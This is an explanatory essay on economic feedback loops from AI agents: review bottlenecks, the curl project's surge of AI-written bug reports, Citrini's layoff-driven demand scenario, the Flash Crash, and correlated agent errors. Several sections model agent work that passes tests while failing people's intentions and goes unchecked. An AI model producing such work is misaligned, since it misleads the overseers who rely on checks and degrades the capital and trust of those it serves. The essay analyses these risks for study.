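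An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, because AI companies have to sell what people want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Agents could trade with one another and build factories for paperclips and staples, while people who could no longer pay got nothing. On his view, the ownership of capital determines whose wishes the market serves, as well as who can afford to live.

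Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, at least to prevent people from creating locust-like agents or letting them grow powerful. These limits might restrict reproduction, military power or the settlement of space. He doubts anyone yet knows whether such control is possible, since selection happens at many levels and an enforcing authority's own values could drift. He also sees a serious danger that an authority strong enough to enforce the limits could become a tyranny or end learning and experiment.

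## Work that arrives faster than people can check it

The buyers in Ely and Szentes's model fail because they can't see which machines over-copy. Many institutions face a more ordinary difficulty, which is finding time to check the work they receive. Their staff can tell good work from bad if they look at it, and they usually have time to look at all of it because the work takes effort to produce. Courts, journals, employers, public consultations and software projects all depend on few people submitting much.

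Effort also discourages people whose submissions have little chance of success. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for every genuine security flaw that outsiders report. If a report takes $100 of work, it is worth sending only if it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If an agent can write it for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough. The company could then receive a thousand reports for every real flaw, even though its rules haven't changed.

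Hiring depends on the same kind of sorting. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for jobs. Employers would pay considerably more for workers whose applications closely fitted the job before language models became available, but not afterwards. In the economists' simulation of a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models. Employers would lose this information about workers' ability even if they had time to read every application.

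### A queue with tireless senders

Suppose a desk can check 100 items a week. Items arrive at random, and some take longer to check than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(100 − n) weeks, where n is the number of arrivals per week.

| Arrivals per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of items at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1/20 of a week (two working hours) | 4 |
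| 95 | 1/5 of a week (one working day) | 19 |
| 99 | one week | 99 |
| 200 | keeps rising | grows by 100 every week |

If a desk can check 100 items a week, going from 80 to 99 arrivals a week adds less than a quarter to the work but makes the wait 20 times as long. At 200 arrivals a week, the desk is 5,200 items behind after a year, and a new item has to wait another year. Human senders eventually tire or run out of time, which gives the desk a chance to catch up, but agents can keep sending for as long as someone pays for the compute.

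The backlog grows by the same amount each week, so growth is not yet runaway. A feedback loop arises if people who get no answer send more, as job seekers may do. If the desk discards whatever it has not checked by the end of the week, and half of the senders it ignored try again, 200 new items a week lead total arrivals to settle at 300. If nine in ten try again, arrivals settle at 1,100. If everyone does, arrivals rise by 100 every week, and if everyone sends two items for each one discarded, arrivals grow exponentially.

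### From one desk to a whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of having a person check the result is

c = w · t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes for mistakes to show, and S is the stock of human experience. Someone can judge a picture in seconds, but may need years to judge a business strategy. Firms give a task to agents when that costs less than a human worker, and check the result only when checking costs less than they have budgeted for it. Cheaper compute therefore adds to the tasks that agents do without adding to those that people can afford to check.

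Some of the unchecked work will look fine and fail to do what people wanted. The model calls the amount of such work X:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

In the formula X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share people can check, and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely agents follow human intentions. With 1,000 units of agent work, s = 0.6 and τ = 0.9, X is 40. If agent work grows tenfold while s falls to 0.2 and τ to 0.8, X rises to 1,600.

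This waste enters the equation for capital:

dK/dt = Y − C − X − δK

K is the stock of capital, and dK/dt is how fast it grows. Y is output, C is what people consume, and δK is the capital that wears out. If output is 100, consumption 80 and wear 15, capital grows by 5 when X is zero and shrinks when X is above 5. Output can look healthy while capital shrinks, because bad work that passes its tests counts as output until somebody discovers the fault. The equation holds only if each unit of wasted agent work uses up one unit of output, which need not be true.

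Catalini and colleagues call the stable regime the "Augmented Economy". In it, X stays limited and output grows fast enough to support both agents and human consumption. In the runaway regime, which they call the "Hollow Economy", X grows faster than productivity. Measured output booms while capital and consumption shrink, and the decline probably ends in a sudden crash when hidden faults appear at the same time.

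Part of the danger is that people need practice to build and keep the experience they use to check work. If agents take over three quarters of the junior work that provides this practice, and nothing replaces it, that experience (S) eventually falls by three quarters and checking costs four times as much. Experts who correct agents also produce training data that helps automate their own jobs. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

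However, the core model does not establish that this damage reinforces itself. The damage grows as compute drives automation, automation erodes experience, and the loss of experience makes checking more expensive, but none of this increases the supply of compute, which the model takes as given. Experts' training data would create a feedback loop, but Catalini and colleagues treat that effect only as an extension.

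The model also has a tipping point beyond which an additional agent does more harm than good. If a unit of checked work is worth 1, the agent's net contribution is

s − (1 − τ)(1 − s)

When people can check a fifth of agents' work, this turns negative once τ falls below 0.75. But the formula assigns no value to good work that goes unchecked. If that work counts in full, the threshold drops to 0.375. The result for an economy in which most unchecked work is useful could therefore be positive or negative, depending on how one values that work.

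Which regime occurs also depends on who pays for failures. A firm that bears none of the damage has little reason to check, whereas liability or compulsory insurance would make it spend more on checking. Other factors are whether people keep practising, whether better monitoring reveals mistakes sooner, and whether AI can check the work without repeating the agents' errors. Catalini and colleagues take wages and checking budgets as given and leave the full treatment of the tipping point to a later version, so their model cannot be used to estimate how likely either regime is.

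### How software companies cope

The best field evidence comes from software, because companies keep records of who wrote each change and who checked it. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

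AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. On this stricter test, AI raised output by about 46%. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect remains uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

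Because the number of active developers also grew, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21%, down from about 39%. If these shares apply to the whole increase in volume, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

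Reviewers at the company kept up by checking less, so it avoided the endless backlog of the queue example. Average review time rose by roughly a tenth when a developer adopted AI, but most pull requests still went through. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they would not show faults that take years to surface, which matter most in Catalini's model.

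Open-source projects can also give work little scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Projects approved these AI-assisted pull requests faster when they came from contributors who owned little of the code than when they came from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

Writing more code does not necessarily produce more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching developers and comparing their work before and after they adopted AI tools. The number of code changes they saved rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once they also used interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, developers started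 only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. App stores gained some new apps, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that still needs people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. That is even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If AI and human effort each contributed half of the output at first (a share chosen for illustration), 180% more AI work would raise output by 24%, and unlimited AI work by only 26%. The study does not separate checking from other human work, such as deciding what to build. App use may also have failed to grow because people have no time for more apps.

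### The curl project

An employer can tell its staff to submit less work, but software projects that accept reports from the public have less control over how many they receive. The curl project, which maintains an open-source program for transferring data, used to pay rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of security flaws. By 2025 it was receiving large numbers of worthless reports written with AI.

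LWN reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first tried several milder measures. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project announced the end of its bounty in January 2026. Stenberg says it resumed taking reports on the platform HackerOne in March, still without paying for them.

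Ending the bounty did not reduce the workload. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that junk was no longer a problem, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Around 15% to 16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and many others found ordinary bugs. Ending the bounty may have driven off people who were only after money, but AI tools were also improving, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the decline in junk.

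Good reports can overwhelm a project as easily as bad ones. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and that most were long and detailed. In his 5 June newsletter, he wrote that he had apologised on the project's mailing list because security reports had kept him from merging more of the changes waiting for review. At a 15% success rate, the team had to assess six or seven reports for each vulnerability it found.

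The reports were still useful. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and he later counted 81 that the project had confirmed before the year ended. Attackers could have found many of them with the same tools. Commenting on Stenberg's April post, a developer of HAProxy, another open-source program, suggested that the surge would pass because AI was working through a limited backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old. Stenberg was less sure, because the tools keep improving and developers keep adding new bugs.

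### Fees, penalties and limits

Requiring a deposit can deter some of the weak submissions that the effort of producing them used to deter. In the earlier example, an agent writes a report for $1 and a correct one earns $1,000. If the sender also loses a $50 deposit whenever the report is wrong, sending it is profitable only if it has at least about a 5% chance of being right. The company then gets at most about 20 reports per real flaw instead of 1,000. A researcher who is right half the time loses an average of $25 in deposits per report and earns $500, so the deposit hardly discourages good work.

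It would suit curl less well, because a volunteer who expects no reward may not want to risk $50. Some institutions also can't charge whatever they like, because high fees would keep poor people out of court or stop them from commenting on a proposed law, while a wealthy company could pay for thousands of submissions.

Penalties can have the same effect as a deposit if the institution knows who to punish. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the court had to establish that they did not exist. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case involved only a few false citations, not a large number of filings, but it shows how little effort one side needs to create work for everyone else. Lawyers can also lose their reputation and licence, so they have more reason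 to fear being caught than someone using a throwaway account.

Proof of identity would have made curl's bans harder to evade. It would also let a desk limit each person to, say, two items a week. But if the desk can check only 100 items a week, the queue stays stable only when fewer than 50 people use their full allowance. Once agents make submitting easy, many more people may do so, and a limit per person doesn't restrict how many people submit.

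A limit on total submissions can always stop the queue from growing, but it turns good work away. Curl set its limit at zero, accepting no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. The maintainers rested and returned to neglected work. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. He expected a flood when reporting resumed, but in an email on 8 August he said only seven reports had arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity.

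The relief had ended by 5 September, when the team had again paused its assessments to finish a release and faced an "extensive queue". Since 26 October, Stenberg's project has required reporters to file low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues, which reserves the confidential process for the most serious ones.

### Checking by AI

Anyone can copy an AI checker, just as anyone can copy an AI sender. If the checker can reject most bad items, the desk's capacity can grow as fast as its workload. Catalini and colleagues warn that this may only create false confidence. Suppose agents make a mistake in one item out of ten. A checker that misses a fifth of the mistakes lets through errors in 2% of all items. One that shares the agents' blind spots and misses four fifths lets through errors in 8%, even though every item is recorded as reviewed.

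The model's large penalty for shared errors is assumed rather than measured. At the company in He's study, AI reviewed most changes and the share that developers had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that the penalty is modest for faults that show up quickly. This result provides little evidence about faults that take longer to appear.

AI reviewers have not removed the human bottleneck so far. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot merged at a rate only about 4% higher than others. Among pull requests written by bots, the rate was about 21% lower for those Copilot reviewed.

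Curl's maintainers had to sort a batch of 45 AI findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, counted five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. One finding was so wrong that the recommended fix would have introduced the reported flaw.

AI checking is safest where a mechanical test can settle the question, as with many mathematical proofs. A software project could require each reporter to supply a program that triggers the alleged flaw, and run it before anyone reads the report. That would shift some of the work back to the reporter. But a person would still have to decide whether the result was a vulnerability or just a bug, and most of the 45 findings were wrong on that point.

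## Layoffs that cut spending: the Citrini scenario

A firm that replaces some of its staff with AI agents saves their wages, but other firms lose the money those workers used to spend. Citrini Research's essay about this effect, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (22 February 2026), alarmed investors that month. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini is an investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, and Alap Shah, a friend of the firm, posed the question behind the essay. Citrini called the essay a scenario, not a prediction. It is not a research finding either, and Citrini invented its news headlines and its statistics for dates after publication.

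### From layoffs to mortgages

In the scenario, coding agents improve so much that companies can build software they used to rent. Software suppliers have to cut prices, so they lay off staff and spend part of the savings on agents. The companies that AI threatens most therefore become its most eager buyers. Their customers also lay off staff and spend part of the savings on agents, which reduces software sales further. ServiceNow, for example, charges per user, so a client that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its licences.

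In the scenario, professionals who lose their jobs take worse-paid ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and newcomers like her push down other drivers' pay. People who still have professional jobs save more in case they are laid off too. Firms that sell to these people lose sales and buy more agents to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini calls this a loop "with no natural brake".

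Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Citrini also puts white-collar workers' share of that spending at about 75%, so if 2% of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only about 1.5%. The larger estimate is possible only if the people who lost their jobs had spent far more than the average white-collar worker, or if frightened colleagues cut back too.

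The losses then reach lenders. Private funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Some of the money behind such loans comes from life insurers, and therefore from household savings. By June 2028, San Francisco house prices have fallen 11% in a year, and more borrowers with excellent credit are missing payments, though far fewer than in 2008.

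Mortgages make a fall in pay more dangerous because the payments stay the same. If the product manager pays $3,000 a month (an invented figure), her mortgage payments go from 20% of her pre-tax income to 80%, even if food and software become cheaper. But Citrini's typical borrower paid 20% of the price up front. After an 11% fall in house prices, a $1 million house would still sell for $890,000, enough to repay an $800,000 loan. The owner would lose the home and much of her savings, but the bank might lose nothing. Banks would suffer large losses only if prices fell further.

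Some share prices fell soon after the essay was published. A commenter in a LessWrong thread of the same name, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reported one-day falls of 6.6% for the delivery company DoorDash, 5.8% for Mastercard and 7.2% for American Express, while the S&P 500 fell 1.0%. The commenter picked these companies because they had fallen. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay may have contributed to that week's market dip. These falls are poor evidence for the spending loop, since investors could have been reacting to another part of the essay, in which agents shop around and avoid fees. DoorDash's owners would lose those fees, but the money would stay with customers, drivers and restaurants.

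### The loop in dollars

Suppose a firm replaces workers who earned $100, and they cut their spending by $80. The firm's owners gain through higher profits and its customers through lower prices. If together they spend $30 of the $100, total demand falls by $50. Other recipients would produce a different result:

| Who gains the $100 | Amount they spend or invest | Change in demand |
|---|---|---|
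| Owners who save almost all of it | $10 | −$70 |
| Owners and customers | $30 | −$50 |
| Customers who spend as readily as the workers did | $80 | $0 |
| Firms that invest all of it | $100 | +$20 |

These amounts are invented. Investment here means paying for something new, such as a data centre. Buying existing shares only passes the money to the seller, who may or may not spend it.

A fall in demand is not yet a runaway. Each dollar of lost sales also reduces the income of workers and owners elsewhere, who might cut their own spending by 40 cents. This happens in any recession. Citrini adds a second effect, in which firms that lose sales replace more staff with agents. If each dollar of lost sales leads firms to replace another a dollars of wages, and each dollar of replaced wages lowers demand by 50 cents, the loop gain is

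g = 0.4 + 0.5a

At a = 0.4, the gain is 0.6, and the initial $50 fall grows to $125 before it stops. The fall keeps growing without limit only if a reaches 1.2, meaning that firms replace at least $1.20 of wages for each dollar of sales they lose. Citrini does not estimate the value of a, although its claim that the loop has no brake depends on it.

In the scenario, AI also improves every quarter, adding a new shock each time. With a gain of 0.6, a $50 shock every quarter would eventually deepen the shortfall by $125 a quarter. That decline would be severe and lasting, but it would not speed up by itself. It would if the money firms saved on wages paid for faster AI progress, as Citrini assumes. That link depends on the research loop described earlier, whose gain probably remains below one.

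### Benefits, taxes and interest rates

Unemployment benefits weaken the loop at its first step. If the government borrows money to replace half the lost wages, the workers are $50 worse off and cut their spending by $40. Owners and customers still spend $30, so demand falls by $10 instead of $50. Further layoffs also reduce demand by less, so the loop gain becomes 0.4 + 0.1a. At a = 0.4, the total fall is about $18, compared with $125 without benefits.

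If the government instead taxes the owners and customers to pay for the same benefits, those groups spend $15 less and demand falls by $25. Borrowing therefore supports demand more in the short run. The government could prevent any initial fall in demand by borrowing $62.50 for benefits, but the workers would still be $37.50 worse off than before they lost their jobs.

A central bank can cut interest rates so that other people borrow and spend more. If they spend an extra $50, firms have no shortfall to react to. This works less well when rates are already near zero or households are too indebted to borrow. Cheaper loans may also help firms buy more agents. Citrini (2026) correctly objects that rate cuts can't make human work scarce again, and wages might stay low for the reasons in Restrepo's model. But the spending loop stops if somebody else buys what the displaced workers used to buy.

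### The case against a collapse in demand

The best-known reply came two days later from the trading firm Citadel Securities. Its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight, argues that automation lets an economy produce more at lower cost. In the national accounts, everything an economy produces counts as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. So if measured output booms, at least one of these must rise too, and total demand cannot collapse.

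This is a good objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates through the economy. But it doesn't rule out the whole scenario, in which the US is in recession by the second quarter of 2027 and output is falling. An economy can become able to produce more yet produce less because firms can't find buyers, and the accounts would still balance.

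Citadel Securities also points out that owners spend or invest part of their profits and pay tax on them. A lasting collapse would therefore require agents to replace nearly all workers, investment opportunities to disappear and governments to fail to redistribute the gains. Demand can still fall after a modest number of layoffs, as the arithmetic above shows, if the people who gain save most of the money. But the drop would last only if lower interest rates and higher benefits both failed to restore demand for years, and Citrini gives little reason to expect that.

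In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited this period in answer to Citrini's critics. It gives Citrini some support, because it shows that workers can wait a long time to share in rising productivity. But output kept growing, so stagnant wages need not cause a collapse in demand. Allen thinks the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s, long before AI agents.

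### Spending on data centres

Firms' spending on agents also adds to demand. In Citrini's own example, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. If the displaced workers cut their spending by 80% of their lost pay, they spend $24 million less. But AI suppliers receive an extra $15 million. If they spend all of it on chips, electricity and buildings, and the company's owners and customers spend 30% of the $15 million the company saves overall, total demand falls by only $4.5 million.

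The fall is larger if suppliers keep much of the money as profit or buy chips abroad. If only a third of their extra income returns to the American economy, the fall is $14.5 million. Citrini does expect Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips and much of the memory, to do well while American consumers cut back.

Citadel Securities put American investment in AI at about $650 billion, or 2% of output. Spending on that scale can offset many layoffs, but it can also stop. Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* gives a 15% probability to a scenario in which a collapse in AI investment causes a recession, with output falling by 1.5% over three quarters and unemployment rising by two percentage points. In this scenario, the Federal Reserve responds by cutting interest rates sharply. Aberdeen has also added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs", inspired by Citrini's memo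 but based on what it considers more coherent economics.

A shortage of compute could slow the layoffs. Citadel Securities argues that replacing white-collar workers would take orders of magnitude more compute than firms now use, which would raise the price of compute until people were cheaper for some tasks. But in the scenario, an agent does the product manager's work for $200 a month, while she costs $15,000, so the agent's price could rise 75-fold before she became cheaper. If Citrini is right about the cost of agents, a shortage would do little to slow the layoffs unless demand for compute grew far faster than supply.

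### Speed

According to Citadel Securities, new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. Firms also have to reorganise and deal with regulators and legal liability, and AI's ability to improve itself does not remove these delays.

Citrini answers that threatened companies can't delay adopting AI. This may be true of software companies losing customers, but much less so of hospitals or local governments. Even Citrini's fast adopters set budgets once a year and review them halfway through, and displaced professionals live on their savings for two or three quarters before cutting back spending. If each round of the loop takes six to nine months and the gain is 0.6, demand takes two to three years to complete nine tenths of its fall.

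That delay leaves time for new benefits or several rounds of rate cuts, but it can also hide the problem. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns in *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* that national statistics tend to lag behind changes inside firms. It proposes that the European Union test its benefits, training and tax systems against a case in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years. Governments could then agree on a response before unemployment rises.

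In the forum thread, one participant asked why the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, couldn't solve the problem by creating money and giving it to households. Another replied that having the power to act doesn't guarantee acting in time, and that even a 95% chance of success would leave a 5% chance of the disaster that investors worry about. This is a fair defence of Citrini, since the memo claims only to explore an unlikely risk, but it is much weaker than the claim that the loop has no brake. Sending the money would not be hard, as a participant noted, because the tax authority already has payment details for many Americans and the government made similar payments during the pandemic.

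### Taxing income that no longer comes from wages

Paying for benefits over many years is harder. Citrini describes federal revenue as essentially a tax on people's time, and in its scenario that revenue falls 12% below official projections. Suppose the government takes 25% of wages and 15% of profits. When $100 moves from wages to profits, the government loses $10 just as more people need help. The tax on profits would have to rise to 25% to recover that $10, and higher to pay for new benefits.

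Participants in the forum thread regarded taxing capital as a normal policy, but doubted that politicians would agree to it quickly or that governments could always collect the money. Profits are easier to move abroad than wages. Governments could borrow in the meantime, unless lenders lost confidence in their ability to tax the new income. To limit the spending loop, governments would have to tax the income from agents before cautious lenders made borrowing expensive.

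### Looking for the loop in the data

When Citadel Securities replied, US unemployment was 4.28%. Job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, new business applications were growing fast, and data-centre projects were adding construction jobs. The share of Americans who used generative AI at work every day was roughly stable. These figures contradict any claim that a collapse had already begun in February 2026. They can't show what agents have done since, because models that can finish a week's work arrived later in the year.

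The survey of daily use also fails to count agents that replace workers, because it asks people whether they use AI. A firm could automate a whole department without any increase in the share of its remaining staff who use AI.

National unemployment can also miss losses in a small group. If another 500,000 recent graduates became unemployed, the American unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. Evidence from a single firm can miss losses at other firms. The software company in He's study employed more active developers as its use of AI grew, but it may have won business from competitors that were shrinking.

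Job losses in occupations that agents can do would show only the first step of the loop. The later steps would distinguish it from simple replacement of workers and from an ordinary recession:

| What to measure | Replacement without a loop | Citrini's loop | Ordinary recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that agents can do | Fall | Fall first | Fall along with other jobs |
| Consumer spending | Holds up | Falls first where displaced workers live | Falls widely |
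| Spending on agents | Rises | Rises most at firms that lose sales | Usually falls with other investment |

Citrini's scenario also includes figures that can be compared with official statistics. American job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, and weekly claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, mostly from white-collar workers. An ordinary recession could produce either figure, but it would not as easily explain the scenario's fall in labour's share of output from 56% to 46% in four years. The earlier fall from 64% to 56% took fifty years.

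The most direct test is whether lost sales make firms automate faster. Economists could compare similar retailers in cities with many and few displaced professionals. If the retailers that lost customers bought more agents and replaced more staff than the others, the comparison would give an estimate of *a*, the number that Citrini leaves out. If they only cut staff and investment as retailers usually do in a downturn, *a* would be close to zero, and the result would be an ordinary recession, the kind that benefits and lower interest rates are meant to counter.

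## Automated trading and pricing

Feedback loops between trading programs run far faster than Citrini's spending loop. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, such programs helped push American share prices down by more than 5% within minutes, and most prices soon recovered. The programs were much simpler than AI agents, but investigators could study a record of every trade, so it is unusually easy to see how the loops worked and what stopped them.

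### The Flash Crash

Two American regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, published their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints their summary. The trouble started in the E-mini, a contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and that investors use to bet on the whole market or protect against a fall. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day, and by 2:30 p.m. offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

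At 2:32, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Officials identified the firm to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale at least as large, the firm had sold partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

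High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, which increased the volume and so made the fund's program sell faster.

By 2:45:13, few other buyers were left. Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing the same ones back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7%. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, sales of 1,100 contracts then moved the price by more than 1% in about half a second.

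At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. It had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It kept selling until about 2:51, adding roughly 40,000 more during the recovery. The market could evidently absorb a sale of this size, but at 2:45 it lacked buyers able and willing to respond within seconds.

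### What drove the fall and what stopped it

One feedback loop ran through trading volume. Suppose each contract the fund sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute, as other traders passed it on. The program would respond by selling another 0.09m contracts, so the loop gain was 0.09m. At m = 5 the gain would be 0.45, and each round of selling would be larger than the last only if m exceeded about 11. The published figures don't give m. In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, but the fund's sales caused only part of that trading.

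In a second feedback loop, the falling price led potential buyers to withdraw, so the next sale moved the price further. Between 2:30 and the low point, offers to buy shrank by a factor of about 45. If a sale's effect on the price is inversely proportional to those offers, the same sale would have moved the price about 45 times as far.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts and classified 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about a third of trading in the three days before the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 that the fund was selling. Their trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed, so the crash can be explained without a sudden change in their behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, first written in 2010, concluded that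 high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

The fund's role is less certain. The market data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders designed to trade immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

The damper was a five-second pause in trading, designed for chains of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level (Kirilenko and colleagues). The exchange paused trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new price. High-speed traders can complete many rounds of trading in five seconds, so the pause gave slower buyers a chance to catch up. CME Group (2010) credits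 the pause with the recovery. The timing supports this, although bargain hunters might have returned anyway.

Dampers worked less well for individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, which protected the firms but removed buyers from the market. Some sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", token offers at absurd prices that firms posted because they were required to always quote a price. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

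A pause on one exchange does little if sellers can go elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in several shares, including Accenture, but CME Group reports that orders went to other venues, possibly with fewer buyers, and prices there kept falling. Accenture traded at one cent just before 2:48.

The SEC soon introduced circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500. These pause trading in a share after a large move in its price. The SEC banned stub quotes later in 2010, and in 2012 it approved price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent price. Separate rules halt the whole market after a steep fall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) examines the four such halts of March 2020. Prices fell that month for a real reason, the pandemic, and a pause can only give people time to think about bad news.

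Kirilenko and colleagues think that flash crashes shake confidence briefly but probably do little harm to how well markets allocate money and risk. By that standard, the 6 May crash was violent, but the system it disturbed was fairly stable. The same loop would be more dangerous in a market where no exchange could pause trading and nobody could cancel the trades afterwards.

### What copying adds

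Hadfield and Koh cite the Flash Crash as an example of correlated errors. The example is imperfect because the crash involved different programs following different rules, not copies of one agent.

Suppose n agents each make an error with variance s², where variance is the average squared size of the error. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The sum of the errors has variance ns² from the agents' separate errors, plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

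s² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

With 1,000 agents, this is 0.001s² if the errors are independent, but about 0.5s² if r is 0.5. The table shows how many independent agents would give an equally accurate average.

| Correlation | Typical error of the average, 1,000 agents | 1,000 agents are as good as | 1 million agents are as good as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% of one agent's error | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 91 | 100 |
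| 0.1 | 32% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between agents' errors makes a million agents together no more accurate than 100 independent ones. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the shared part of the error remains.

Hadfield and Koh's condition for informative prices is therefore demanding. It requires agents' mistakes to be independent and to average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each misjudge what their owners would pay for a bag of coffee by about $1, and the price moves with the average. If the errors are independent, the price is typically wrong by 3 cents. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.5, it is typically wrong by 71 cents. If every agent also overvalues coffee by 50 cents, adding more agents does not remove that error.

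Competition between sellers might not correct the mistake. If the price rises by 71 cents, roasters produce more coffee until the price falls back to their costs. The price then looks normal, but people have bought too much coffee and too little of something else. Traders can profit from noticing an overpriced share by betting against it, but there is no similar bet for someone who notices that a bag of coffee is unwanted.

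Some distortions could benefit shoppers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which prices fall because agents' choices differ from what their owners want, and shoppers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the agents' mistakes.

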